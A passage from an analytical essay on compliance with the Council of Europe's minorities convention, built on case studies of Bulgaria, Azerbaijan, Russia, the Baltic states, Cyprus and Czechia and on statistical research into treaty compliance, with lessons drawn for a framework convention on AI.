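Article 3 of the Minorities Convention lets members of national minorities choose whether the authorities treat them as members, and they must not be disadvantaged for their choice. The treaty's explanatory report says that nobody can arbitrarily choose to belong to any minority, because the choice has to be linked to "objective criteria relevant to the person's identity". Neither text mentions police files, census forms or school enrolment.

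The experts got to those subjects country by country. The Council of Europe's *The Framework Convention* (2016), the fourth commentary, recalls that they criticised the compulsory recording of ethnicity in identity documents and in the internal records of bodies such as the police and health services. It cites opinions on Germany, Russia and Ukraine from the first cycle, on Ukraine again from the second, on Ireland and Russia from the third, and on the Czech Republic from the fourth. By 2016 the experts had drawn several rules from the one sentence in Article 3:

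- The authorities may not impose a minority identity on anyone.
- People may identify with more than one group, or with a minority and the majority at once.
- They may claim minority rights in some situations and not in others.
- They must be free not to answer census questions about ethnicity, and officials may not infer it from a name or a language.
- The authorities may question a person's choice only in rare cases, for example where the person acts solely to gain a benefit.

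Suppose a man in eastern Germany has one parent who speaks Sorbian, the language of a small Slavic minority, and one who speaks only German. The text of Article 3 lets him choose to be treated as a Sorb. The experts read it as also letting him describe himself as both Sorb and German, send his daughter to an ordinary German school, and still ask to use Sorbian at the town hall. He does not have to prove his descent unless there is reason to doubt his good faith.

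The experts also used Article 3 to limit how states could read the vaguest words in the language articles. Some countries grant rights, such as using a minority language with local officials, only where the minority makes up a minimum share of the population. If that minimum is 20% and the minority makes up just over 20%, a few people who decline to register could cause all their neighbours to lose the right. They would then feel obliged to register, and their choice would no longer be free. The commentary concludes that authorities must apply such thresholds flexibly. The experts were still making the same kind of point ten years later, according to the Council of Europe's *Croatia should strengthen intercultural dialogue and lower thresholds for minority-language use* (2026).

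The treaty doesn't define "national minority", so the experts go through it article by article and ask who should have each right, rather than first settling which groups qualify. Article 6, on tolerance and protection from discrimination and violence, applies to everyone in the country. The experts think some other rights must be open to all national minorities. States may set preconditions for a third group of rights. A government that recognises only a few traditional minorities can therefore still expect questions about how it treats everybody else.

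In the fifth cycle, the experts divided their advice into recommendations for immediate action and further recommendations, and used stronger language each time a government ignored the same point. In the sixth, starting with Denmark, they choose ten priorities for each country. These are easier to follow up than a long list, though a government might take the choice as permission to neglect everything else.

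The commentaries also help the experts stay consistent when the membership changes. The mandates of ten of the 18 experts, including the president, ended on 31 May 2026. Their successors have a written position on Article 3 and do not have to reconstruct it from dozens of opinions.

### Did states agree to any of this?

Governments can object that they never accepted these readings. They never agreed on a definition of "national minority", and some filed declarations with their own. On this view, a committee set up to assist the ministers should not use interpretation to add what the negotiators refused to write down. The fourth commentary acknowledges that governments have sometimes disapproved of the experts' interest in how whole societies integrate, and cites early examples in the Danish and German comments on the first opinions.

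The experts reply that the missing definition leaves each state some room to decide who holds the rights, but not unlimited discretion. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must carry out its treaty commitments in good faith and interpret them in the light of their purpose. The experts also argue that the drafters deliberately made the Minorities Convention a "living instrument", whose meaning has to adjust as societies change, and they compare this with how the European Court of Human Rights interprets its own convention.

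The good-faith argument is sound, but it rules out only the extremes. A state with a large, settled minority could not honestly ratify the treaty and then adopt a definition of "minority" that excludes that group. States can still honestly hold a wide range of less extreme positions. The argument does not establish that Denmark has to cover more than the German minority in South Jutland, or that a 20% threshold for bilingual forms is too high.

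The comparison with the court is weaker because states gave the European Court of Human Rights the power to interpret its convention in binding judgments, while they gave the Advisory Committee the task of helping the ministers evaluate what governments have done. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can shape a treaty's meaning only if it establishes the agreement of the parties, and a panel of independent experts cannot agree on their behalf. The experts' interpretations carry more weight when the Committee of Ministers repeats them in a resolution, because governments have then adopted them.

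The experts can be ambitious because their opinions are not binding. If they were, governments would probably have fought much harder over Article 3, or kept the committee under the tight control of 1997. The experts have made the loose duties more specific but not more enforceable. A minority association can now point to a published standard and show that its government falls short of it, but the government can still answer that it never agreed to that standard.

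The AI Convention would largely avoid this quarrel, because governments themselves would issue any recommendations on how to interpret it, through the Conference of the Parties, so no party could easily complain that outsiders had rewritten its duties. But a government that wants to keep "as appropriate for the context" vague would take part in the discussions where others try to define it.

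## What states did with the recommendations

Governments have responded to the Advisory Committee's advice in different ways. Bulgaria has refused one recommendation for more than twenty years, Azerbaijan disputes the committee's findings, and Russia has left the treaty. Estonia and Latvia abolished language tests for election candidates while they were negotiating to join the EU, and Cyprus and Czechia made changes long after they had joined. Comparing these countries helps to explain why some governments refuse the advice, because the countries differ in both outcome and outside pressure. They are not a representative sample, so the comparison cannot show how often governments follow the advice.

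### Bulgaria's refusal to cover Macedonians

Some Bulgarian citizens consider themselves ethnic Macedonians and want the Minorities Convention to protect them. The government holds that no such minority exists. The Council of Europe's *Opinion on Bulgaria* (2006), which the experts adopted in May 2004, strongly encouraged the government to examine, together with the people concerned, whether the treaty could cover them. It gave the same advice about the Pomaks, who are Bulgarian-speaking Muslims, and suggested inviting both groups onto the national council on minority questions.

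The experts have raised the matter in all five of their opinions on Bulgaria. The Council of Europe's monitoring page, *Bulgaria*, lists when they adopted the first four. OMO Ilinden Pirin, a Macedonian group in Bulgaria, quotes the second opinion, and Republika's news report *The Council of Europe calls on Bulgaria to enter into dialogue* summarises the fourth. The experts adopted the latest, the Council of Europe's *Fifth Opinion on Bulgaria* (2024), in May 2024.

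| Opinion adopted | The experts' advice on Macedonians | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Examine whether the treaty can cover them, and talk to them | They do not meet the objective criteria for a distinct identity |
| March 2010 | The treaty can protect a group that the state has not recognised | Identifying oneself as Macedonian is not enough |
| February 2014 | Open a genuine dialogue with them | The Bulgarian Academy of Sciences finds no distinct Macedonian ethnicity or language |
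| May 2020 | Enter into dialogue with every group that wants protection | Bulgaria protects individuals and does not acknowledge collective rights |
| May 2024 | Apply the treaty article by article and give decisive weight to a person's own choice | The advice is "of subjective nature with no further relevance" |

The experts and the government read the explanatory report's phrase "objective criteria relevant to the person's identity" differently. A woman in Blagoevgrad, in southwestern Bulgaria, might call herself Macedonian and keep up what she regards as Macedonian traditions. The experts would start from her choice and question it only in rare cases, perhaps by looking at her own language, religion or customs. The government first asks whether a Macedonian minority exists. Relying on the Academy, which in 2019 called Macedonian a written regional form of Bulgarian, it concludes that there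 is none, regardless of how the woman herself lives.

In its reply to the latest opinion, the Government of Bulgaria (2024) defended this position by pointing out that the treaty does not define "national minority" and by quoting the explanatory report on "programme-type provisions" that leave states some discretion. It also said that the explanatory report is legally binding in Bulgaria because parliament included it in the law ratifying the treaty. The Council of Europe itself does not treat such reports as authoritative.

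So the vague wording gives Bulgaria a respectable legal argument, but it does not explain why the government would not even talk to the people concerned. By the time of the Council of Europe's *Third Opinion on Bulgaria* (2014), ten years after the first advice, the authorities had not consulted Macedonians or Pomaks about the treaty. The experts pointed out that a state can apply the treaty to a group without formally recognising it, and a meeting would have committed the government to even less.

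The experts have not always been consistent either. In 2004 they inferred from a February 2000 Constitutional Court decision that Bulgarian law treated Macedonians as a distinct ethnic group. In 2024 they cited the same decision as denying that a Macedonian "ethnos" exists in Bulgaria.

The government also points to the 2021 census, in which 1,143 people declared themselves Macedonian, as proof that anyone is free to do so. That number was down from about 10,000 in 1992 and 5,071 in 2001. Bulgaria's population shrank by 18% between 2001 and 2021, while the number of declared Macedonians fell by 77%, so emigration and low birth rates probably don't explain most of the drop. The experts reported in 2014 that people had been discouraged or prevented from declaring a Macedonian identity. Some may also have stopped thinking of themselves as Macedonian, and the census cannot separate the two groups.

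The Committee of Ministers adopted its first resolution on Bulgaria in April 2006, when the EU still had the most influence over the country. The government had not given way to EU pressure on this point when Bulgaria joined the EU in January 2007.

### A firm duty and a binding judgment

Bulgaria has also refused for years to register associations that promote Macedonian identity. It cannot blame loose wording, because Article 7 of the Minorities Convention requires states, without qualification, to ensure respect for minority members' freedom of association. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the same freedom, so the associations could go to court.

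The European Court of Human Rights has found violations in 12 such cases, according to MIA's *Macedonians in Bulgaria unable to enjoy access to individual minority rights* (2024), a news agency's summary of the fifth opinion. The first judgment in the main group of cases became final in April 2006. The court held that Bulgaria had interfered disproportionately with freedom of association, partly because the associations had not advocated violence or other undemocratic means.

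The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises how states carry out the court's judgments. In its September 2024 decision on *United Macedonian Organisation Ilinden and Others group v. Bulgaria*, it deplored that Bulgaria still routinely refused to register these associations more than 18 years later, mainly because the authorities disapproved of their goals. It also stressed that the judgments do not oblige Bulgaria to recognise a Macedonian minority or to register every association that applies.

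Bulgaria did change its procedure. Since January 2018 a registration agency has handled applications instead of the courts, and by September 2024 a working group was considering further amendments. The next applicants were refused anyway. The Government of Bulgaria's *Communication from the authorities* (2026) contains the appeal court's decision in one such case:

1. In April 2025 seven people founded an association called United Macedonian Organization – Ilinden, and in July they applied to register it.
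2. The agency refused within days, and a district court upheld the refusal on 30 July.
3. On 8 October the Sofia Court of Appeal dismissed their final appeal.

Many of the appeal court's reasons were formal. The minutes did not give the time and exact place of the founding meeting, the signatures were on a separate page, and the rules did not make clear who could admit new members. These defects may have been real, and the founders could have corrected them. But the court also objected to the association's aims, and better paperwork would not have removed that objection. The founders wanted to protect Macedonian heritage and protest against what they called forced assimilation. The judges said this gave the impression of a Macedonian ethnic group whose rights the state had infringed, and that an association with such aims was "aimed at dividing the nation".

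The refusals have had few consequences for Bulgaria. BTA's *Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly Ends Monitoring over Bulgaria* (2025) reports that the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) ended its special monitoring of the country in the same month. PACE still asked for progress on the refused associations. In April 2026 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Bulgaria had violated another Macedonian activist's freedom of association, according to Scoop's *Bulgaria Violated Freedom Of Association By Denying Registration* (2026).

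Bulgaria and its critics give opposite accounts of what the country has done. President Iliana Iotova told the Council of Europe's Secretary General in September 2026 that Bulgaria had carried out all the recommendations so far, according to a Macedonian press report, Vecer's *ЛИЦЕМЕРИЕ И ИЗГОВОРИ* (2026). The European Free Alliance, a European party that campaigns for minorities, describes the state's measures as largely "formal expressions of desire" in its *Report Macedonians in Bulgaria 2025* (2026). The appeal court's decision supports the critics on the point that matters most to the applicants, because they still have no registered association.

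The case is a warning for the AI Convention, which relies on national authorities for enforcement. A national agency and national courts turned the associations away in Bulgaria. An independent regulator can correct a ministry that breaks the rules, but it will be of little use if it shares the ministry's view of who deserves protection.

### Where Bulgaria did less than a loose duty requires

Minority-language teaching is a better test of loose wording, because states only have to "endeavour" to provide it where there is "sufficient demand". Bulgarian schools offer minority languages as an optional subject for two hours a week in the first seven grades. More than 508,000 people declared themselves Turkish in 2021, but the number of pupils learning Turkish has fallen sharply since the 1990s. Nearly 228,000 people gave Romani, the language of the Roma, as their mother tongue, but no pupils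 study it as a mother tongue.

A government could argue that parents do not want the lessons. In 2014 the experts asked Bulgaria to find out whether this was true, and to look at what might be discouraging parents from asking for them. They had heard of no attempt to measure demand since their previous opinion. Ten years later they again asked for regular assessments and concluded that the teaching on offer "does not meet the obligations enshrined in the Framework Convention".

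A state can fall short even of a duty this loose, and the experts can say so. Bulgaria would have a good defence if it had surveyed parents and found little interest. The wording still helps Bulgaria, because nobody can prove that demand is sufficient until someone measures it.

Bulgaria has done more for the Roma, whom it accepts as a minority. In 2004 the experts described high drop-out rates, isolated pupils and poor access to health care. By 2024 more Roma children were attending school, fewer were leaving early, and the state was paying for health mediators, who help Roma patients deal with the medical system. Forced evictions and bad housing remained serious problems. Outside money may explain part of the progress, since the experts noted in 2004 that external donors funded many Roma programmes. But the contrast with the Macedonians suggests that the government chooses which groups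 to help and isn't simply unable to act.

### Azerbaijan's dispute with the experts

Azerbaijan retook the Nagorno-Karabakh region in September 2023, and almost all of the region's ethnic Armenians, more than 100,000 people, left. The experts discussed these events in their fifth opinion on Azerbaijan, which the Council of Europe published on 18 November 2024. They also called on the country to revise its laws on the media and non-governmental organisations.

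The foreign ministry rejected the opinion the same day. Aghajanova (2024), in *Azerbaijani MFA addresses views on European Council's Framework Convention*, reports its main objections:

- Azerbaijan's own report covered 2017 to 2022, so events in 2023 were outside the monitoring cycle.
- The experts concentrated on Armenians, neglected other groups and ignored Azerbaijanis whom Armenia had expelled.
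- They relied on sources that they did not identify.
- The media and NGO laws had nothing to do with the purpose of the opinion.

The objection about dates is weak. The rules let the experts collect their own evidence, and the experts consider events after the period a government chooses to report on, including events that favour the government. Bulgaria submitted its fifth report in October 2021, and the experts gave it credit for a plan against antisemitism that it adopted in October 2023.

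The objection about the two laws is not much stronger, because the Minorities Convention protects minority members' freedom of association and access to the media. A law that makes it hard to run any NGO also restricts minority NGOs.

The complaint about unnamed sources is more reasonable, and Bulgaria made it too. A government cannot check an allegation properly if it does not know where or when the event happened. The experts may have good reason to withhold names, especially where people fear reprisals, but they could often give more detail about the event.

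The ministry promised no changes. It acknowledged that the experts had recognised some of its efforts, but called the rest political. It disputed the facts, the dates and the experts' right to discuss them. Unlike Bulgaria, it hardly relied on the treaty's loose wording, so it could have made the same objections under a treaty with much firmer duties. The EU also could not use the prospect of membership as pressure, because Azerbaijan is not a candidate.

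### Russia's withdrawal

In both the first and third monitoring cycles, the experts criticised Russia for recording people's ethnicity in official files, so Russia had evidently not resolved the issue in between.

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained bound by the Minorities Convention, which non-members can also belong to, until its own withdrawal took effect in August 2024. By then, the experts had been unable to complete the fifth monitoring cycle, according to the Council of Europe's 14th activity report. Observing from a distance, they saw fewer opportunities to use and learn minority languages, and they reported that the army was conscripting minority members in disproportionate numbers.

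Russia's departure is poor evidence that loose treaties fail, because it followed a war and an expulsion, not a dispute over a recommendation. Russia had also stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and that treaty is much stricter and has a court rather than an expert committee.

According to the activity report, millions of people lost the treaty's protection when Russia withdrew. Before withdrawing, Russia had used minority rights to justify attacking Ukraine, although under Article 21, nothing in the treaty permits acts against another state's territorial integrity.

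### Reforms before joining the EU

The best evidence that recommendations can change national law comes from countries that wanted to join the EU, which makes it hard to credit the treaty with the changes. In *In Defense of Speaking Out*, Korkeakivi (2008) writes that criticism based on the Minorities Convention helped to abolish rules in some countries that required election candidates to prove they spoke the state language. He adds that the EU and the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the OSCE, a European security organisation, had echoed this criticism.

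Korkeakivi does not name the countries, but Estonia and Latvia fit the description. Both had large Russian-speaking minorities and dropped their language requirements for candidates during their EU negotiations, Estonia in 2001 and Latvia in 2002. Estonia was already bound by the Minorities Convention, but Latvia did not ratify it until 2005.

Latvia made the same reform without being a party, so the treaty was not necessary for it. Latvia had other reasons to act. It wanted to join NATO as well as the EU, and in April 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it in the case of a Russian-speaking candidate whom officials had struck off the list. The treaty may still have helped in Estonia by giving the EU and the OSCE a standard to cite, but two countries are too few to measure how much it helped.

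Bulgaria's parliament passed an important law against discrimination in September 2003, and it took effect in January 2004. The experts welcomed the law, but they cannot have prompted it, because they did not adopt their first opinion on Bulgaria until May 2004. According to that opinion, the law was part of Bulgaria's work to implement an EU directive on racial equality.

Bulgaria kept the law after joining the EU. In 2014 the commission that enforces it was still handling complaints and had just received a larger budget, but the experts thought minorities' problems were not high on its agenda. The overall climate had also worsened by then, with more racism in politics and the media. In 2024 the experts were still asking the government to equip the commission better and make it more active.

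Bulgaria also shows how little the experts can achieve on a similar issue once a country has joined. Its electoral code requires parties to campaign in Bulgarian. The experts have repeatedly asked the government to allow other languages, but in 2024 it again defended the rule, arguing that every citizen should be able to understand a campaign message. The rule differs from the language tests for candidates that Estonia and Latvia changed when they had something to gain from it, but both kinds of rule limit how minorities take part in elections.

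### Changes after joining the EU

Some governments act without the prospect of EU membership. Cyprus, which joined the EU in 2004, originally applied the Minorities Convention to its Armenians, Maronites and Latins, whom its laws call "religious groups". It has since extended the treaty to the Cyprus Roma, article by article. Eurac Research's *Council of Europe Recap* reports that the experts welcomed this decision in their sixth opinion, adopted in July 2025.

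Bulgaria has rejected this same approach. Cyprus gave the Roma access to rights, although its national laws still do not recognise them as a group to be protected. The experts' method therefore lets a government help people while avoiding an argument about recognition. It is probably easier to use for a group like the Cyprus Roma than for Bulgaria's Macedonians, whose existence as a group is part of a long dispute between Bulgaria and North Macedonia about history and language.

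The EU may still have influenced Cyprus. In 2020 the European Commission called on member states to adopt new strategies for Roma equality, and Cyprus, Bulgaria and Spain all have one that runs to 2030. This pressure is weaker than the threat of refusing membership, but reforms after accession may also reflect EU influence.

Czechia has expanded women's right to use a surname in its minority-language form. Czech surnames for women usually end in "-ová", which many minority families do not use. The experts counted the change as progress, but they may have had little influence on it. Since 2022 Czechia has allowed any woman to choose a surname without the ending, in response to a wider demand about women's names. In 2024 the government also gave the Georgian community a seat on its council for national minorities, which now includes 15 groups.

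The experts want Czechia to put up more bilingual signs. Polish is the only minority language on these signs, because only the Polish minority reaches the required 10% of a municipality's population. In 2008 Korkeakivi cited this threshold as an example of a relatively low one. By 2025 the experts were asking the government to stop applying such thresholds strictly, partly because about 32% of people had declared no ethnicity in the last census. The experts had come to expect more under the same treaty wording. That is useful for minorities, though a government might reasonably complain that the standard keeps changing.

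The United Kingdom recognised the Cornish as a national minority under the treaty in April 2014. Domestic politics might explain the decision, since the Liberal Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, held three of Cornwall's six parliamentary seats and faced a general election the following year. EU accession cannot explain it, because the UK had joined what became the EU four decades earlier.

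### How much the treaty influences law and courts

Korkeakivi argues that the treaty has real influence and that the experts' findings "regularly yield concrete results", particularly when the EU or another powerful organisation repeats them. He headed the secretariat that supports the treaty's monitoring, so he knew the material well but was hardly neutral. His assessment is more believable because he credits other organisations with some of the results. This also implies that the findings achieve less on their own.

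He accepts that the treaty's wording is a weakness. Critics joked that some people might not feel obliged to pay tax if tax law were written like the article on language teaching. He answers that the treaty has to work in very different countries, that not every government wanted it, and that it perhaps had to be less clear to be adopted. He expects the monitoring to supply the missing detail over time.

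One of his examples is a problem for this defence. Some countries still banned minority-language signs that the public could see, even on private businesses. The experts' criticism had made officials apply the bans less strictly, but the bans remained in law. Article 11(2) of the treaty requires states to recognise minority members' right to display private signs in their own language. More detail from the experts would not have helped much, because the duty was already clear.

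Korkeakivi also notes that the European Court of Human Rights has referred to the experts' findings in its judgments. This could matter a great deal, because it lets non-binding advice influence binding rulings. But courts can also use European texts against minorities. In October 2019 the Sofia Appeal Court concluded that Bulgaria had no Macedonian minority, based on a definition from a 1990 recommendation by the Parliamentary Assembly. The Assembly had been trying to promote minority rights, but the court used the definition to reject an association of Macedonians who had suffered under communism.

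### Wording, sanctions or unwillingness

In these cases, governments did no better on firm duties than on loosely worded ones, which suggests that loose wording is not the main reason they ignore advice.

| What the experts wanted | Wording of the duty | Strongest outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the Macedonians (Bulgaria) | No definition of "national minority" | EU accession, until 2007 | Refused in every cycle |
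| Cover the Roma (Cyprus) | No definition of "national minority" | Monitoring, and EU policy on Roma | Done, article by article |
| Teach Turkish and Romani properly (Bulgaria) | Qualified | Monitoring | Still inadequate in 2024 |
| Register Macedonian associations (Bulgaria) | Firm | Binding court judgments | Refused again in October 2025 |
| Allow private minority-language signs (several countries) | Firm | Monitoring | Milder practice, but bans still in law in 2008 |
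| Let candidates stand without a language test (Estonia) | Firm but unspecific | EU accession | Done in 2001 |

The Minorities Convention does not define "national minority", and Cyprus used that gap to include a group while Bulgaria used it to exclude one. Bulgaria has also resisted both a vague duty and a firm one concerning Macedonians. In each of these refusals, the government rejected the idea behind the duty, much as France does by staying out of the treaty.

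Missing sanctions are a better explanation than loose wording, but only if "sanction" means a consequence the government cares about. A binding judgment did not persuade Bulgaria to change, even though the Committee of Ministers pressed it for two decades. The prospect of EU membership probably did persuade Estonia and Latvia, because they badly wanted to join and could have been kept out. Even that prospect had limits, since Bulgaria joined the EU without changing its position on Macedonians. The EU may never have pushed hard on this point, in which case the threat was not really tested.

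Loose wording still makes it harder to show that a government has failed. The refused associations could get a court, the Committee of Ministers and a UN body to say that Bulgaria had broken its obligations. The woman in Blagoevgrad who wants the Minorities Convention to cover her has only the experts' opinion, and her government can reply that it reads the treaty differently. The associations are still unregistered, but the ruling has made Bulgaria's refusal much harder to defend, and it sets out clearly what a future government would have to do to change course.

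## Statistical studies of treaty design and compliance

Bulgaria resisted firm duties as well as loose ones, but evidence from a few countries cannot establish whether loose wording weakens compliance in general. Studies of many countries or treaties offer a broader test, but only an indirect one, because hardly any measure how vague the duties are. Most measure whether a country has joined a treaty, and some measure monitoring or penalties.

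### Two theories of why states comply

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they join. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a government's lack of money or expertise, or changes that take longer than outsiders expect, rather than to defiance. Scholars call this the managerial theory because it treats a breach as a problem to manage. Its remedies include technical and financial help, open reporting and better ways to settle disagreements.

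One of their examples is late reporting under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without help, so punishing them would not have worked.

Chayes and Chayes also defend some vagueness. They note that negotiators may be unable to agree on anything more exact, and that a general standard can work well if people trust those who apply it. But they accept that some governments joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to comply. They also concede that nobody can verify how often states keep their treaties in general, and they present the tendency to comply as a working assumption rather than a finding.

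Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing how demanding the treaty is. They call this the treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

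They use a simple model of trade to argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement:

1. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its promise.
2. The only deterrent is that the other country will retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a time.
3. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, two periods of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable.
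4. Even permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37%, because beyond that point cheating pays too well.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, such as how much governments value future gains, but deep treaties often need penalties that shallow ones can do without.

This model fits the Minorities Convention badly. Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that a country's treatment of its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little reason to police it. Denmark could not sensibly punish Bulgaria for violating the convention by closing Denmark's own German-language schools. Any penalty would have to come from elsewhere, as it did when the EU could refuse a country membership.

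The AI Convention may come closer to the trade case where it deals with private companies. A government that imposes costly rules on its AI companies could lose business to countries without them, and would therefore care whether others comply. But the treaty gives it no penalty to use against those that don't. Regulating companies also raises a problem that the managerial theory describes well. Chayes and Chayes note that when a treaty aims to change private behaviour, the state must build a working regulatory system at home, and even rich countries cannot be sure that theirs will succeed.

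### How a loose treaty can score higher and do less

Suppose ten states each run 100 public chatbots, and in each state 40 of them tell users they are talking to a machine. Under a loose treaty, the states must "seek to ensure" such notices where appropriate, and reviewers accept 45 as a reasonable effort. Nine states raise the number of chatbots with notices to 46, and the tenth does nothing. Under a firm treaty, each state must put notices on at least 90. Four states reach 90, and the other six stop at 60.

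| | Loose treaty | Firm treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Notices required per 100 chatbots | 45 | 90 |
| States that comply | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Extra chatbots with notices, all states together | 54 | 320 |

The loose treaty's compliance rate is more than twice the firm one's, but the firm treaty adds almost six times as many notices. Ranking the two by compliance would therefore wrongly put the loose treaty first.

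Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling treaty complied fully with its quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They still think compliance can serve as a rough first guide to effectiveness, since governments normally write treaties to ease a problem. Using compliance this way is reasonable for a treaty with a demanding target, but much less so for one that requires states only to "endeavour".

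### Why parties and non-parties are hard to compare

Selection makes it hard to measure a treaty's effect by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not, because the two groups may have differed before the treaty existed. A government that already runs minority-language schools gives up little by promising them, so it is more likely to join. A researcher who later finds more such schools in the countries that joined may credit the treaty with schools that existed before it.

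von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, shows how large this problem can be. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation for each country in each year. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations, or 26%. Those that had not did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%.

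The gap of 50 percentage points is weaker evidence of a treaty effect than it appears, because much of the change came before countries accepted the duty. Among the countries that eventually accepted it, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they did so. The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII once they had removed most of their restrictions.

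Beth Simmons had earlier estimated the treaty's effect after adjusting for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth. Von Stein also tried to correct for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her method estimates whether the unexplained reasons for joining are correlated with the unexplained reasons for complying. She found that they were, and correcting for this shrank the treaty's estimated effect. She concluded that joining the treaty had little effect of its own.

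Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed this. They paired countries that had similar records and economies but differed in whether they had accepted the duty, and compared what happened next. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

| Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison, with no adjustment | 50 points |
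| Simmons's original estimate, adjusted for measurable differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein's estimate, also adjusted for unmeasured differences | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins's estimate from matched countries | 24 points |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the second and third are for a country in the second year after its last restriction, while the fourth is for the year after a country accepted the duty. The fourth is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. Still, every adjustment removes close to half of the simple gap, or more.

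Simmons and Hopkins make two good points in reply to von Stein. When they removed only her correction for unmeasured differences, the estimate rose from 13 to just 16 points. Most of the drop from 27 therefore came from her other technical choices, especially how she accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. They also argue that a treaty can both attract well-behaved governments and improve their behavior. A government may join because it expects to comply, then keep its promise in a crisis because breaking it would hurt its reputation. Their own method has a weakness too, because it assumes that the paired countries have no important unmeasured differences.

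Article VIII is also a favourable case for compliance because the duty is precise, the IMF monitors it, and investors may react when a country breaks it. Neither framework convention has all of these advantages, so even the lower estimates could be too optimistic for them.

The same selection problem would bias a simple comparison of the Minorities Convention's 38 parties with the eight Council of Europe members outside it. France stayed out because it rejects the idea of minority rights, and Hungary joined early partly because it cared about Hungarians abroad. Any difference in how the two countries treat minorities today would reflect those attitudes as well as the treaty.

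### What happened after countries joined human rights treaties

Hathaway's study is closer to the two framework conventions because it concerns human rights. She compared 166 countries over nearly forty years, looking at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. For torture, she and her assistants turned the US State Department's annual country reports into scores from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture). The civil liberties scores come from Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, and run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

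| Commitment | What the score measures | Average for countries that joined | Average for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Torture | Torture | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Optional complaints by other states under that convention | Torture | 2.06 | 2.85 |
| UN covenant on civil and political rights | Civil liberties | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Optional complaints by individuals under that covenant | Civil liberties | 2.94 | 4.65 |
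| European convention on preventing torture | Torture | 1.86 | 1.67 |

These are simple averages, so selection affects all of them, most clearly those for the two optional procedures. Countries that allowed other states to complain about torture had much better scores than the rest, while members of the torture convention as a whole scored about the same as non-members. Hathaway found that countries with worse torture records were less likely to accept complaints by other states, but not less likely to join the convention. Outside scrutiny apparently deterred some governments that were willing to promise not to torture.

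That supports part of the criticism of framework conventions, since some governments will make a promise if they do not expect anyone to hold them to it. But the ban on torture is strictly worded, so weak supervision can make even a strict promise easy to give.

The European convention in the table is the one most similar to the Minorities Convention, because its independent experts visit countries and inspect places of detention. Its members scored slightly worse than non-members, but the difference is too small and the comparison too crude to suggest that the visits did harm.

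Hathaway then adjusted for wealth, democracy, war, population, the previous year's score and lasting differences between countries. She found no treaty reliably associated with better practices, and several associated with worse ones. Among fully democratic countries, however, some results suggested that ratification was associated with better practices.

She does not conclude that treaties cause abuse, because governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined. But she thinks ratification could sometimes do harm by relieving pressure for real change. For example, a government facing demands for a law on AI in public services could ratify the AI Convention, claim that it had acted, and then put off the law. This is most likely where governments get credit for joining and nobody checks what they do afterwards.

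Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time*, argues that human rights monitors have become stricter. They look harder for abuses, find more of them and object to conduct they might once have ignored. A country could therefore improve and still get the same score. Fariss built a statistical model that allows for this change in standards and found a positive relationship between ratifying the torture convention and respect for human rights.

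This undermines Hathaway's most pessimistic results, though a positive relationship still does not prove that the treaty caused the improvement. Rising standards also affect the record of the Minorities Convention. The Advisory Committee now expects more on bilingual signs, for instance, so a simple count of its criticisms could rise while conditions stayed the same or improved.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) found that human rights treaties brought the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. She argues that people there have both a reason to use a treaty and some freedom to cite it in court, in parliament or at a protest. People in stable democracies may not need to use one, while people under dictatorships may be too afraid to.

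Chayes and Chayes would expect repressive governments to improve eventually, since they see human rights treaties as the start of a long process. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) tested this in *Justice Lost* and found no improvement in highly repressive states even many years after ratification. Time probably helps when a government lacks money or trained staff, but much less when it objects to the duty itself, as Bulgaria does with its Macedonian associations.

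These studies suggest that human rights treaties help in some countries and do little in others, even though most of the duties studied are firm. None of the studies isolates the effect of loose wording.

### Does reporting help without penalties?

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied the reports that governments submit under the UN torture convention. They found that taking part in the reporting process was associated with less torture, probably because the reports drew attention to the subject at home. Campaign groups wrote their own "shadow" reports, newspapers covered the reviews, and members of parliament raised the subject.

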